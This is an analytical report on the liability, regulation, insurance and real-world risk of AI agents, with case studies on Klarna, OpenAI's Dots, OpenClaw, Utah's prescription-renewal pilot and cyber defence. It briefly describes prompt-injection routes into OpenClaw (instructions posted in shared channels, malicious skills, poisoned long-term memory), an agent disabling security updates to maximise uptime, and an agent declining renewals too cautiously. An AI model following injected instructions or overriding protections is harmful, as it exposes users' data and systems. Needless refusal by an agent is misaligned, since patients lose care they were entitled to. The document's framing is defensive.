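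In *Quoine v. B2C2* (2020), a fault on a cryptocurrency exchange led a customer's trading program to sell ether at about 250 times the market price. The exchange reversed the trades, and Singapore's Court of Appeal held that it had no right to. The court decided whether the seller had knowingly exploited a mistake by looking at what the programmer knew when he wrote the program. This made sense because the program followed fixed rules. A language model chooses many of its own steps, so its programmers' knowledge would reveal much less about why it made a particular trade.

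### The EU's new product liability rules

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) makes manufacturers strictly liable for certain harm from defective products, including software. A recital reproduced by the legal database Lexaris extends this liability to software supplied through the cloud and treats providers of AI systems as manufacturers. The directive covers products that reach the market or enter service after 8 December 2026.

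EU countries must write the directive into national law by 9 December. Less than four months before the deadline, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had done so, and twelve others had drafts, according to the law firm Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026).

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The injured person must prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but not that anyone was careless. A court will presume a defect if the manufacturer fails to disclose relevant evidence, or if the product obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. It can also presume a defect if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that a defect is likely. The manufacturer can try to rebut any of these presumptions, so the outcome may depend on the agent's logs.

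Two other rules matter especially for agents. A manufacturer owes an injured person the same compensation even if someone else contributed to the harm, so the provider of a defective agent would owe no less if an attacker's hidden instruction played a part. The manufacturer also remains liable for defects caused by software updates it controls.

A deployer that only uses an agent it bought is not a manufacturer under the directive. It may become a manufacturer if it builds an agent for its own use or substantially modifies an existing agent. The model developer may also be liable if its model counts as a defective component.

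However, the directive covers only some kinds of damage:

| Harm from a defective agent | Does the directive cover it? |
|---|---|
| It gives a command that injures someone | Yes |
| It deletes a person's family photos | Yes, if the loss of private data causes a loss that national law compensates |
| It deletes a car rental firm's bookings | No, because only people can claim, and the data is for professional use |
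| It wrongly refuses a customer's $150 refund | No, because the loss is purely financial |
| It pays $1,000,000 of a company's money to a fraudster | No, because the loss is purely financial and falls on a company |

The directive would therefore do little about most losses that Agents B and C could cause. Victims can still rely on contracts and national negligence law. The directive also excludes free, open-source software developed or supplied outside a business, so a person harmed by a hobbyist's agent would need another basis for a claim.

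### Why the EU AI Act doesn't count Agent C as high-risk

The EU AI Act sets safety duties but does not give victims a general right to compensation. Fines imposed by the EU's AI Office go into the EU budget. The Act still affects who pays, because breaking a mandatory safety rule can lead a court to presume that a product was defective under the product liability directive.

According to the European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, the Act has no separate category for agents, so they fall under the rules for AI systems and for the models inside them. Transparency rules have applied since 2 August 2026 to agents that deal with people, such as Agent B. The Commission calls its views on agents preliminary.

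Among permitted AI systems, those classed as high-risk face the strictest duties, including risk management, logging and human oversight. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for a list of sensitive uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices. Most systems already on the market before the relevant date will have to comply only if their design changes significantly.

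According to the European Commission's non-binding *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), intended purpose is "the only relevant determinant" of whether a system for one of the listed uses is high-risk. Adding human approval doesn't change the classification. Splitting the work among several agents doesn't avoid a high-risk classification, because agents that together serve a high-risk purpose count as one system. A provider can claim an exemption for a narrow procedural or preparatory task, unless the system profiles people.

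Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Under EU Law*, apply the Act to common kinds of agent. Recruitment agents are high-risk, while an agent that processes invoices and triggers payments is not, unless it also judges people's creditworthiness. Applying their classification to four versions of these agents shows what it leaves out:

| Agent | High-risk under the Act? |
|---|---|
| Ranks job applicants but can't contact them; a person decides | Yes |
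| Ranks applicants and sends rejections without approval | Yes |
| Agent C with a $20,000 cap | No |
| Agent C without a cap | No |

Purpose is a sensible way to identify whose rights are at stake. Even a read-only recruitment tool can lead to someone being denied a job, and a score based mainly on access might underrate that harm. But purpose alone doesn't show whether an agent can lose $20,000 or $1,000,000, or whether it only recommends a rejection or also sends it. The cyber security agencies' advice to keep agents to low-risk tasks would exclude C, yet the Act does not class it as high-risk.

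The framework from Liu and colleagues scores autonomy and access instead, and it does put C in the top tier. But it doesn't distinguish the two versions of C either, because a spending cap doesn't remove the authority to pay.

Access and autonomy do matter elsewhere in EU law. Nannini and colleagues report that the draft standard on risk management requires providers to consider a high-risk system's autonomy. The European Commission says that a model's autonomy and use of tools can help determine whether the model poses systemic risk, which brings extra duties for its developer. Neither rule would limit C's access to a bank account. Hacker and Holweg argue in *A pragmatic approach to regulating AI agents* that oversight should shift to the "orchestration layer", where agents interact with one another and with outside systems. That would tie the law more closely to what an agent can do.

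Classifying agents by purpose also creates a problem for general office agents. If a provider markets an agent for almost any task and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the European Commission would treat it as high-risk. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) warns that this may set a high bar for providers. The product behind Agent A could therefore be high-risk even though the company uses it only for meeting summaries. A deployer can also take on a provider's duties by giving a system a new high-risk purpose, such as by using a meeting assistant to screen job applicants.

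### A gap in the guidance for US banks

American banks have less specific guidance on agents. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2, 2026), issued with two other regulators, replaces 2011 guidance on the models banks use to estimate risks and values. A footnote excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving".

The exclusion doesn't exempt banks from managing the risks of agents. In the same footnote, the regulators tell banks to rely on their broader risk management, and the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell points out that the usual expectations still apply. The guidance isn't enforceable even for the models it covers, though regulators can act against unsafe practices, so excluding agents deprives banks of advice without changing their legal duties. In July 2026, the regulators were still planning to ask for information about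 banks' use of agents, according to the consultancy CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026). Until they issue something more specific, a bank accused of negligence can't use SR 26-2 to show what reasonable care with an agent requires.

### How contracts divide the loss

Companies can divide losses among themselves by contract. The model developer usually has a contract with the agent provider, which has another with the deployer. Software contracts commonly exclude liability for indirect losses, such as lost profits, and cap liability for other losses, often at the fees paid over the previous year. They may also include an indemnity, a promise by one party to cover certain claims against another.

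Suppose a company deploys an agent from a provider that caps its liability at $50,000, and the model developer caps its liability to the provider at $20,000. If a fault in the model causes the company to lose $1,000,000, the company can recover at most $50,000 from the provider and bears at least $950,000 itself. The provider may recover up to $20,000 of what it pays from the developer.

Such caps weaken the provider's reason to improve the agent. At a failure rate of 1 in 20,000, the $1,000,000 loss averages $50 per task, but the provider's share is only $2.50. A fix that prevented the failure for $10 per task would be worth making, but the provider would lose money on it unless the deployer paid more.

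A better contract assigns each loss to the party that can prevent it most cheaply. The provider could accept a higher liability cap for failures of the software that enforces C's payment limit, while the deployer remains responsible for the permissions it chose. The developer could promise notice before it changes the model, so the others have time to repeat their tests. All three need access to the logs, or they may never agree on which failure caused the loss. Reed Smith advises companies to settle who is responsible for safety updates and to secure the information they would need to defend against a claim.

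A contract between companies doesn't take away an outsider's right to sue. Under the European Union directive, a manufacturer can't use a contract to limit what it owes an injured person. After paying a claim, it can try to recover money from other liable companies. But it can agree in advance not to seek money from a small software supplier, which leaves the manufacturer with more of the loss.

### Insurance without much loss data

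Insurance can protect a company from a loss it could not survive and ensure that victims get paid. An insurer's premium has to cover expected claims, running costs and a margin in case the estimate is wrong. For C without a cap, handling 2,000 invoices a year, expected claims from the rare failure could be very different:

| Probability of the rare failure | Expected yearly claims without a cap | Expected yearly claims with a $20,000 cap |
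|---|---|---|
| 1 in 200,000 | $10,000 | $200 |
| 1 in 20,000 | $100,000 | $2,000 |
| 1 in 2,000 | $1,000,000 | $20,000 |

An insurer that can't tell which rate is right may refuse to cover C, charge a very high premium, or insist on the cap. It can also make the company pay the first part of each loss, so the company still has a reason to be careful.

Existing insurance policies may not cover every harm an agent causes. A crime policy could cover losses from a false invoice, a cyber policy those from a hidden instruction, and a professional liability policy those from bad advice, but an agent's own mistake may not clearly fit any of them. Some insurers now explicitly exclude AI. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. A deployer therefore has to check whether its policy covers unauthorised actions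 by an agent that no outsider has attacked.

Other insurers cover AI directly. Munich Re has sold policies since 2018 that pay when an AI system performs worse than agreed. Such policies suit frequent, measurable errors like B's, because tests can give the insurer a reasonable estimate of the error rate. Tests are much less useful for estimating how often a rare failure like C's will happen.

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that offers insurance for AI agents, also created AIUC-1, a standard for certifying them. The standard covers security, safety, reliability, data and privacy, accountability, and effects on society. Auditors check a provider's safeguards, and testers try to make the agent fail. An insurer can use the results to decide whether to offer cover and at what price.

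An insurer that has to pay when a certified agent fails has good reason to demand useful safeguards. But the start-up also benefits when more companies seek certification, which could encourage it to make the standard easier to pass. A certificate for the provider's product can't show that a deployer has chosen sensible permissions. Only claims records can show whether certified agents cause smaller losses than similar uncertified ones.

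Those records are the main thing insurers lack. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* cites a finding from a Gallagher Re and MIT report that generative AI lawsuits in the United States grew 978% between 2021 and 2025. But insurers can't work out a failure rate or the cost of a failure from a count of lawsuits, and this count includes disputes that have nothing to do with agents.

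An insurer would need to know how many agents it covers, what each can access, which model each runs on, and the cost of every failure. Even then, estimating the rate of large losses would take a long time. If 3,000 insured agents ran for a year without a $1,000,000 claim, the rule of three would give an upper bound of 0.1% on the yearly claim rate, or $1,000 of expected claims per agent. That bound is too low if the agents share a model and could fail together. A model update could also make the past year's record a poor guide to the next.

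## The balance in four fields of use

Insurers have few claims to learn from, so the best evidence on whether an agent is worth its risk comes from organisations that already use one. Customer service, personal assistance, medicine and cyber defence differ in who benefits, who bears the losses and what a person would do without the agent. In all four fields, much of the published evidence comes from the company that sells or runs the agent.

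### Customer service at Klarna

In 2024, the Swedish payments company Klarna introduced an assistant built on OpenAI's technology. According to TechRadar, Klarna said the assistant handled 2.3 million conversations in its first month, or two thirds of the company's customer service chats, and did the work of 700 full-time staff. Klarna estimated the savings at $40 million a year, according to *What Klarna's AI Did in 30 Days*, a blog post from the software vendor Twig.

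At 2.3 million conversations a month, the assistant would handle about 27.6 million a year and save only about $1.45 on each. If a badly handled complaint costs $30 in repeat contacts and lost business (an invented figure), one extra failure in every 20 conversations would cancel the saving.

In May 2025, Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said the company had given cost too much weight and that quality had fallen as a result. According to Fortune (2025), Klarna planned to invest in human support and was hiring freelance customer service staff, but it was still not replacing other employees who left.

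Klarna also kept the assistant. In the third quarter of 2025, it reported that the assistant did the work of 853 staff, saved about $60 million a year and had cut response times by 82%. The 82% cut matches the drop from 11 minutes to two that Klarna claimed at launch, so it doesn't show further improvement. *Klarna Monetizes Premium Human Support*, investor research from Sacra, gives a similar staffing figure for early 2026.

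All these figures come from Klarna, even when other companies repeat them. They measure cost and speed much better than quality. Klarna reported customer satisfaction "on par" with human staff at launch, but a year later its chief executive was complaining about quality. An average can hide such problems, because many easy questions answered well will outweigh a few serious cases handled badly.

Klarna now uses automation for routine needs and people for high-stakes or delicate ones, according to CX Today. Sacra adds that Klarna is presenting human support as "VIP treatment" and testing a flexible staffing model like Uber's. This could work well if human staff handle the difficult cases. If they mainly serve premium customers, Klarna will keep the savings, but ordinary customers with unusual problems will be worse off.

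The most valuable use here is probably answering routine questions. They are so numerous that they account for most of the savings, and a wrong answer is usually easy to correct. A disputed debt or a suspected fraud can do a customer much more harm, but such cases are rarer, so passing them to staff gives up little of the benefit. Some of these cases are urgent, though. A customer who reports a stolen card at night needs it blocked immediately, and an agent could safely do that because staff can unblock the card in the morning.

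### Personal assistants that act unasked

OpenAI announced personal agents called Dots in September 2026. They can schedule meetings, arrange travel and debug computer systems, according to CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent*. Dots run continuously and look for ways to help without waiting for a request. Fortune's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (2026) reports that they can browse the web, send email and make purchases on their own initiative, through accounts the user connects. In November, OpenAI added a wallet that lets Dots complete purchases, at first for a limited number of adult subscribers in the United States (Slashdot, *ChatGPT's New Wallet Lets AI Agents Shop For You*, 2026).

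OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) lists three main safeguards. Each dot has its own computer, users can write rules about what it may do alone, and a separate check runs before it acts.

These measures are sensible, but each has a weakness. A separate computer protects the files on the user's laptop, but not the email account the user has connected. Rules work only if people write them, and the participants in Yan's experiment mostly chose to be asked each time. A separate check will miss some harmful actions, as Anthropic's did for its coding agent. OpenAI is also describing a product it sells, and its list of safeguards doesn't show how well they work.

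A dot that reads email, opens private files and makes payments breaks the Agents Rule of Two unless someone supervises it. The rule comes from Meta, which also makes the personal agent Muse, the main rival to Dots (TechSpot's *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents* (2026)). Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in October that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up Muse accounts in a month and a half (CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026)).

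At that scale, even a very reliable agent will do some harm. Suppose 10 million assistants each take ten actions a day, and one action in a million does serious damage. That makes 100 serious failures a day, although each user would wait about 270 years on average for one. A user could reasonably accept this risk, but the provider has to plan for daily failures and for a bad update that affects many users at once. Some of the harm would fall on people other than the user, as it did on the stranger who lost a place on the gym's waiting list.

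Of the four fields, personal assistance best fits the claim that the most useful agents are the riskiest. Each account an assistant can open makes it more helpful, but also increases the harm that anyone who takes control of it could do. Doing without an assistant is also a fairly good alternative, since most people can answer their own email and book their own flights. Waiting a day for approval rarely does serious harm, so there is little reason to let an assistant make large or irreversible commitments alone.

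### Singapore's case study of OpenClaw

OpenClaw gives users the same kind of help with fewer built-in protections. People install the free software themselves and operate it through chat services such as WhatsApp and Slack. IMDA's *Case Study* (2026) draws on the experience of government agencies and companies that tried it, including Grab, Microsoft and Tencent.

OpenClaw began as a hobby project and was released in November 2025 without extensive security testing. By late April 2026, a public database listed more than 400 security flaws related to it. Over 100 were high severity, and more than ten were critical, meaning a remote attacker could easily take full control. Its developers had also released more than 100 updates by then. The number of known flaws doesn't show how many users were harmed, and popular open software attracts many people who look for flaws.

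The default settings are a more lasting problem. OpenClaw receives all the permissions of the person who installs it, so it can read any file they can, including stored login details, unless they turn on a sandbox. In a shared Slack channel, it may follow instructions from anyone who posts there. Users can also add downloadable "skills". A security company counted 341 malicious ones on a public marketplace on 1 February 2026 and 824 about two weeks later.

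OpenClaw also keeps a long-term memory, so a hidden instruction can survive a restart and take effect weeks later. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Advisory on Cybersecurity Risks of OpenClaw* therefore recommends rebuilding a compromised agent from a clean copy and checking its memory and connected services.

IMDA advises users to run OpenClaw on a separate device, give it its own accounts, and split the work among several agents with narrow roles. A person should approve payments, code that runs in live systems, messages sent on an organisation's behalf, and deletions of critical data. Software should enforce these approvals, and both that software and the off-switch should be outside the agent's control. IMDA also suggests testing the limits before relying on them. For instance, when asked to clean up a folder, OpenClaw should show what it plans to delete and wait for approval.

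These precautions make the assistant less helpful. IMDA's advice to keep OpenClaw away from payments and sensitive data also rules out much of what people want from a personal assistant, though OpenClaw can still compile research, draft reports and test code. IMDA accepts that there is "an inherent trade-off between safety and helpfulness", and asks users to decide deliberately how to balance the two instead of accepting the default settings.

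The case study gives no failure rates with or without these precautions, so it can't show which are worthwhile. Separate accounts and enforced approval for payments are good first steps because they limit the loss even when nobody recognises an attack.

### Prescription renewals in Utah

Medicine has the clearest example of a staged release. In January 2026, Utah agreed to let an agent from Doctronic, a health technology company, renew prescriptions for patients with stable chronic conditions. State and federal laws technically don't allow this, but Utah waived its requirements, and the US Food and Drug Administration has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

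The pilot is separate from the better-known research on AI diagnosis. In October 2026, Microsoft published a study in *Science* in which its system was right on 83% of very hard cases, compared with 36% for physicians with reference materials (Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence*, 2026). The cases were simulated, so no patient depended on the answers. A system that is excellent at diagnosis could still renew a drug for a patient who no longer tolerates it.

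#### Which drugs and what checks

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) allows the agent to renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but not to start a new drug or change a treatment. The list of 191 eligible drugs includes statins, contraceptives, antidepressants and blood thinners, but excludes controlled substances and injections.

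Medical Economics (2026) reports that the pilot also excludes higher-risk drugs and those that need regular laboratory tests. But the published list of allowed drugs includes levothyroxine, a thyroid drug whose dose doctors usually check with blood tests. The agent is supposed to ask whether patients have had the tests they need.

A patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The software checks a prescription database for a more recent version of the prescription. The agent then asks about the drug's effects, side effects, allergies, other medicines and any change in the patient's health. It either sends the renewal to a pharmacy or passes the case to a doctor. The patient can ask for a doctor at any point. The pharmacist can see that an AI system issued the renewal and can question it.

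Doctors review less as the pilot goes on:

| Stage | Patients | Review by doctors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 | Every renewal, before it reaches the pharmacy |
| 2 | Next 1,000 | Every decision, afterwards |
| 3 | All later patients | 5–10% of renewals each month |

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* instead describes the second stage as a check of 10% of cases. The difference matters because stage two is the first in which patients receive drugs no doctor has approved. Stage three is also likely to miss rare errors. If one renewal in 1,000 is unsafe and doctors review 200 a month, they have about an 18% chance of seeing an unsafe one each month.

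#### Results so far

In the first five months, the agent recommended renewal in 72% of cases and declined to renew in the other 28%. The reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of the recommendations to renew. When the first doctor wanted more information, a second doctor looked at the case, and at least one of the two approved the renewal in 97% of cases. Doctors thought the agent was right to decline in 69% of the clinical cases it passed on, and overly cautious in 31%.

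These results are encouraging but come from Doctronic's own doctors. The standard was also generous, since a renewal counted as appropriate if either of two doctors approved it. The doctors judged each case from the information the agent had gathered, so they might not have noticed if it had failed to ask about a symptom. Utah has since started an independent evaluation.

After about three months, nobody had reported a serious safety incident to the state, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. But a doctor had authorised every prescription, so the result applies to the agent and a doctor together. The numbers are also small, and even 250 patients without a serious error would only put the rate below about 1.2%, by the rule of three.

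The comparison with human doctors is more informative. The State of Utah reported in slides that reviewers agreed with the agent about as often as they agreed with each other. It also reported that the agent was generally too cautious, and that the state removed one drug from the list. One of Doctronic's founders says the company can tune the agent to approve more requests. That would spare some patients an unnecessary wait but probably let through more unsafe renewals, so Doctronic should be more willing to do this for an allergy pill than for a blood thinner.

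#### The dispute over the pilot

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) objected in April that it had learned of the agreement only after it took effect, and it called for the pilot's immediate suspension. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) declined, because doctors were still reviewing every refill. That is a good answer for the first stage but not for the later ones.

The American College of Physicians makes the strongest medical objection. In its letter, the College argues that a refill request can be a chance to notice a worsening condition or a complication, and it opposes renewals that no physician reviews at the time. Checking whether a doctor agrees with the agent's decision would not show that this chance was lost.

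The strength of this objection depends on how doctors handle renewals now. Doctronic's proposal says that clinicians often renew prescriptions without any contact with the patient. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) likewise compared the pilot with the information available in ordinary renewals when the state considered whether the agent should have access to patients' existing health records. The agent's questions may be an improvement if the usual alternative is a quick signature, but they may not be if it is a proper review by a doctor who knows the patient.

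Some patients have no doctor. In explaining a second pilot, the Utah Department of Commerce estimates that shortages leave up to 500,000 residents without adequate access to mental health care. Delay is harmful because a patient who runs out of an antidepressant may relapse, and one who runs out of a blood thinner may have a stroke. Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle attributes 125,000 preventable deaths a year in the United States to people not taking their medication, and about 30% of the problem to difficulty getting prescriptions. These figures come from the seller. They also include people who can't afford their drugs, and easier renewal won't help them.

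After three months, the state itself had no robust evidence of benefit, only anecdotes about round-the-clock service and support in several languages.

A patient far from any clinic gains most from an automatic prescription renewal, but is also the least likely to have a doctor who would notice a mistake. Nobody can undo a dose already taken, though a 30-day renewal does limit how long an error continues.

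Doctronic has obtained malpractice insurance, according to Medical Economics. The agreement also preserves patients' right to seek compensation from the company. Neither the insurance nor this right is evidence that the agent is safe. By October, Utah's programme also included pilots from Legion, Nolla and August AI, and two health systems had signed on, according to *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026). If the state collects the same measurements from each company, it can compare the companies.

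### Cyber defence

Agents can search software for security flaws and write repairs, and a repair to widely used software protects everyone who runs it. The same skill helps attackers, so in April 2026 Anthropic gave its Claude Mythos Preview model only to selected organisations, to help them secure their own software, under a programme called Project Glasswing. Epoch AI's outside review, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit flaws but an unclear practical gain in finding them. Defenders mainly need to find flaws, so the evidence is stronger for the danger than for the benefit.

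A case from October 2026 shows that AI can help find serious software flaws. Researchers used models from OpenAI and Google to audit PHP, a programming language behind an estimated 70% of websites, and found two critical flaws. PHP's developers released emergency fixes, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026). Word of the flaws had leaked early, and the BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation temporarily limited access to their sites as a precaution (TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem*, 2026). The restrictions were disruptive but easy to reverse.

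Searching a copy of the code for flaws is low-risk and highly valuable, provided the findings stay secret until a fix is ready. Changing a live system is more dangerous. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that an agent told to maximise a system's uptime might switch off security updates to avoid restarts. An agent can also install a fix that works but breaks something else. The operator can usually restore the old version, but a hospital or power station may suffer serious harm in the meantime.

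The alternative is for engineers to test each repair first, which gives attackers more time. If testing would catch every faulty repair, it is worth waiting up to

longest worthwhile delay in days = (*q* × *K*) / (*h* × *L*)

where *q* is the chance that an untested repair causes an outage, *K* is the cost of the outage, *h* is the chance per day of a successful attack, and *L* is the loss from one.

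Suppose *q* is 5% and *h* is 2%. For an online shop that would lose $100,000 in an outage and $1,000,000 in an attack, the limit is a quarter of a day, so it should install the repair almost immediately. For a hospital that would lose $5,000,000 either way, the limit is two and a half days. The hospital should test the repair, but it should not wait for a monthly meeting to install it. Either organization could install the repair on a few machines first, or disconnect the affected service while engineers test it.

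The cyber agencies tell organisations never to give agents broad access to critical systems. A defender can follow this advice and still get much of the benefit by letting an agent find flaws and draft repairs, while a person decides when to install them. The advice has a serious drawback when attacks move faster than that person can. Letting an agent isolate a machine for an hour would then be a better compromise than letting it rewrite the machine's software, as long as nothing vital depends on that machine.

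### The four fields compared

In customer service and personal assistance, a deployer can usually hand the riskiest cases to a person without losing much. This is harder in medicine and cyber defence, where the riskiest cases are often too urgent to wait for a person.

| | Customer service | Personal assistants | Prescription renewals | Cyber defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who gains | The company, through lower costs; customers, through faster answers | The user, who saves time | Patients, especially those without a doctor; busy clinics | Everyone who relies on the repaired software |
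| What can fail | Wrong answers; difficult cases treated as routine | Leaked data, unwanted purchases, harm to strangers | An unsafe renewal, or a missed sign of illness | A faulty repair, disabled protection or a leaked flaw |
| Can anyone undo it? | Usually | Purchases often; leaks and sent messages no | Future doses yes; doses already taken no | The software usually; harm during an outage may be permanent |
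| Human alternative | Support staff, who are slower and cost more | Users do the task themselves | A doctor, who may review the case fully or just sign | Engineers, who test repairs but take longer |
| Main limits | Staff take high-stakes cases | User-set rules, separate computers, checks before actions | A fixed drug list, short renewals, staged review | Restricted access to models; human release of repairs |
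| Is the most valuable use the riskiest? | Mostly no | Mostly yes | Partly | No for finding flaws; often yes for changing live systems |
| Where delay does harm | Urgent cases such as stolen cards | Rarely | When a patient runs out of an essential drug | When attackers may already know of the flaw |
| Evidence that comes only from the seller or deployer | Klarna's savings, speed and satisfaction figures | OpenAI's account of its safeguards; Meta's user numbers | Agreement rates from Doctronic's doctors | Little of the evidence here; an outside review tested Anthropic's claims |
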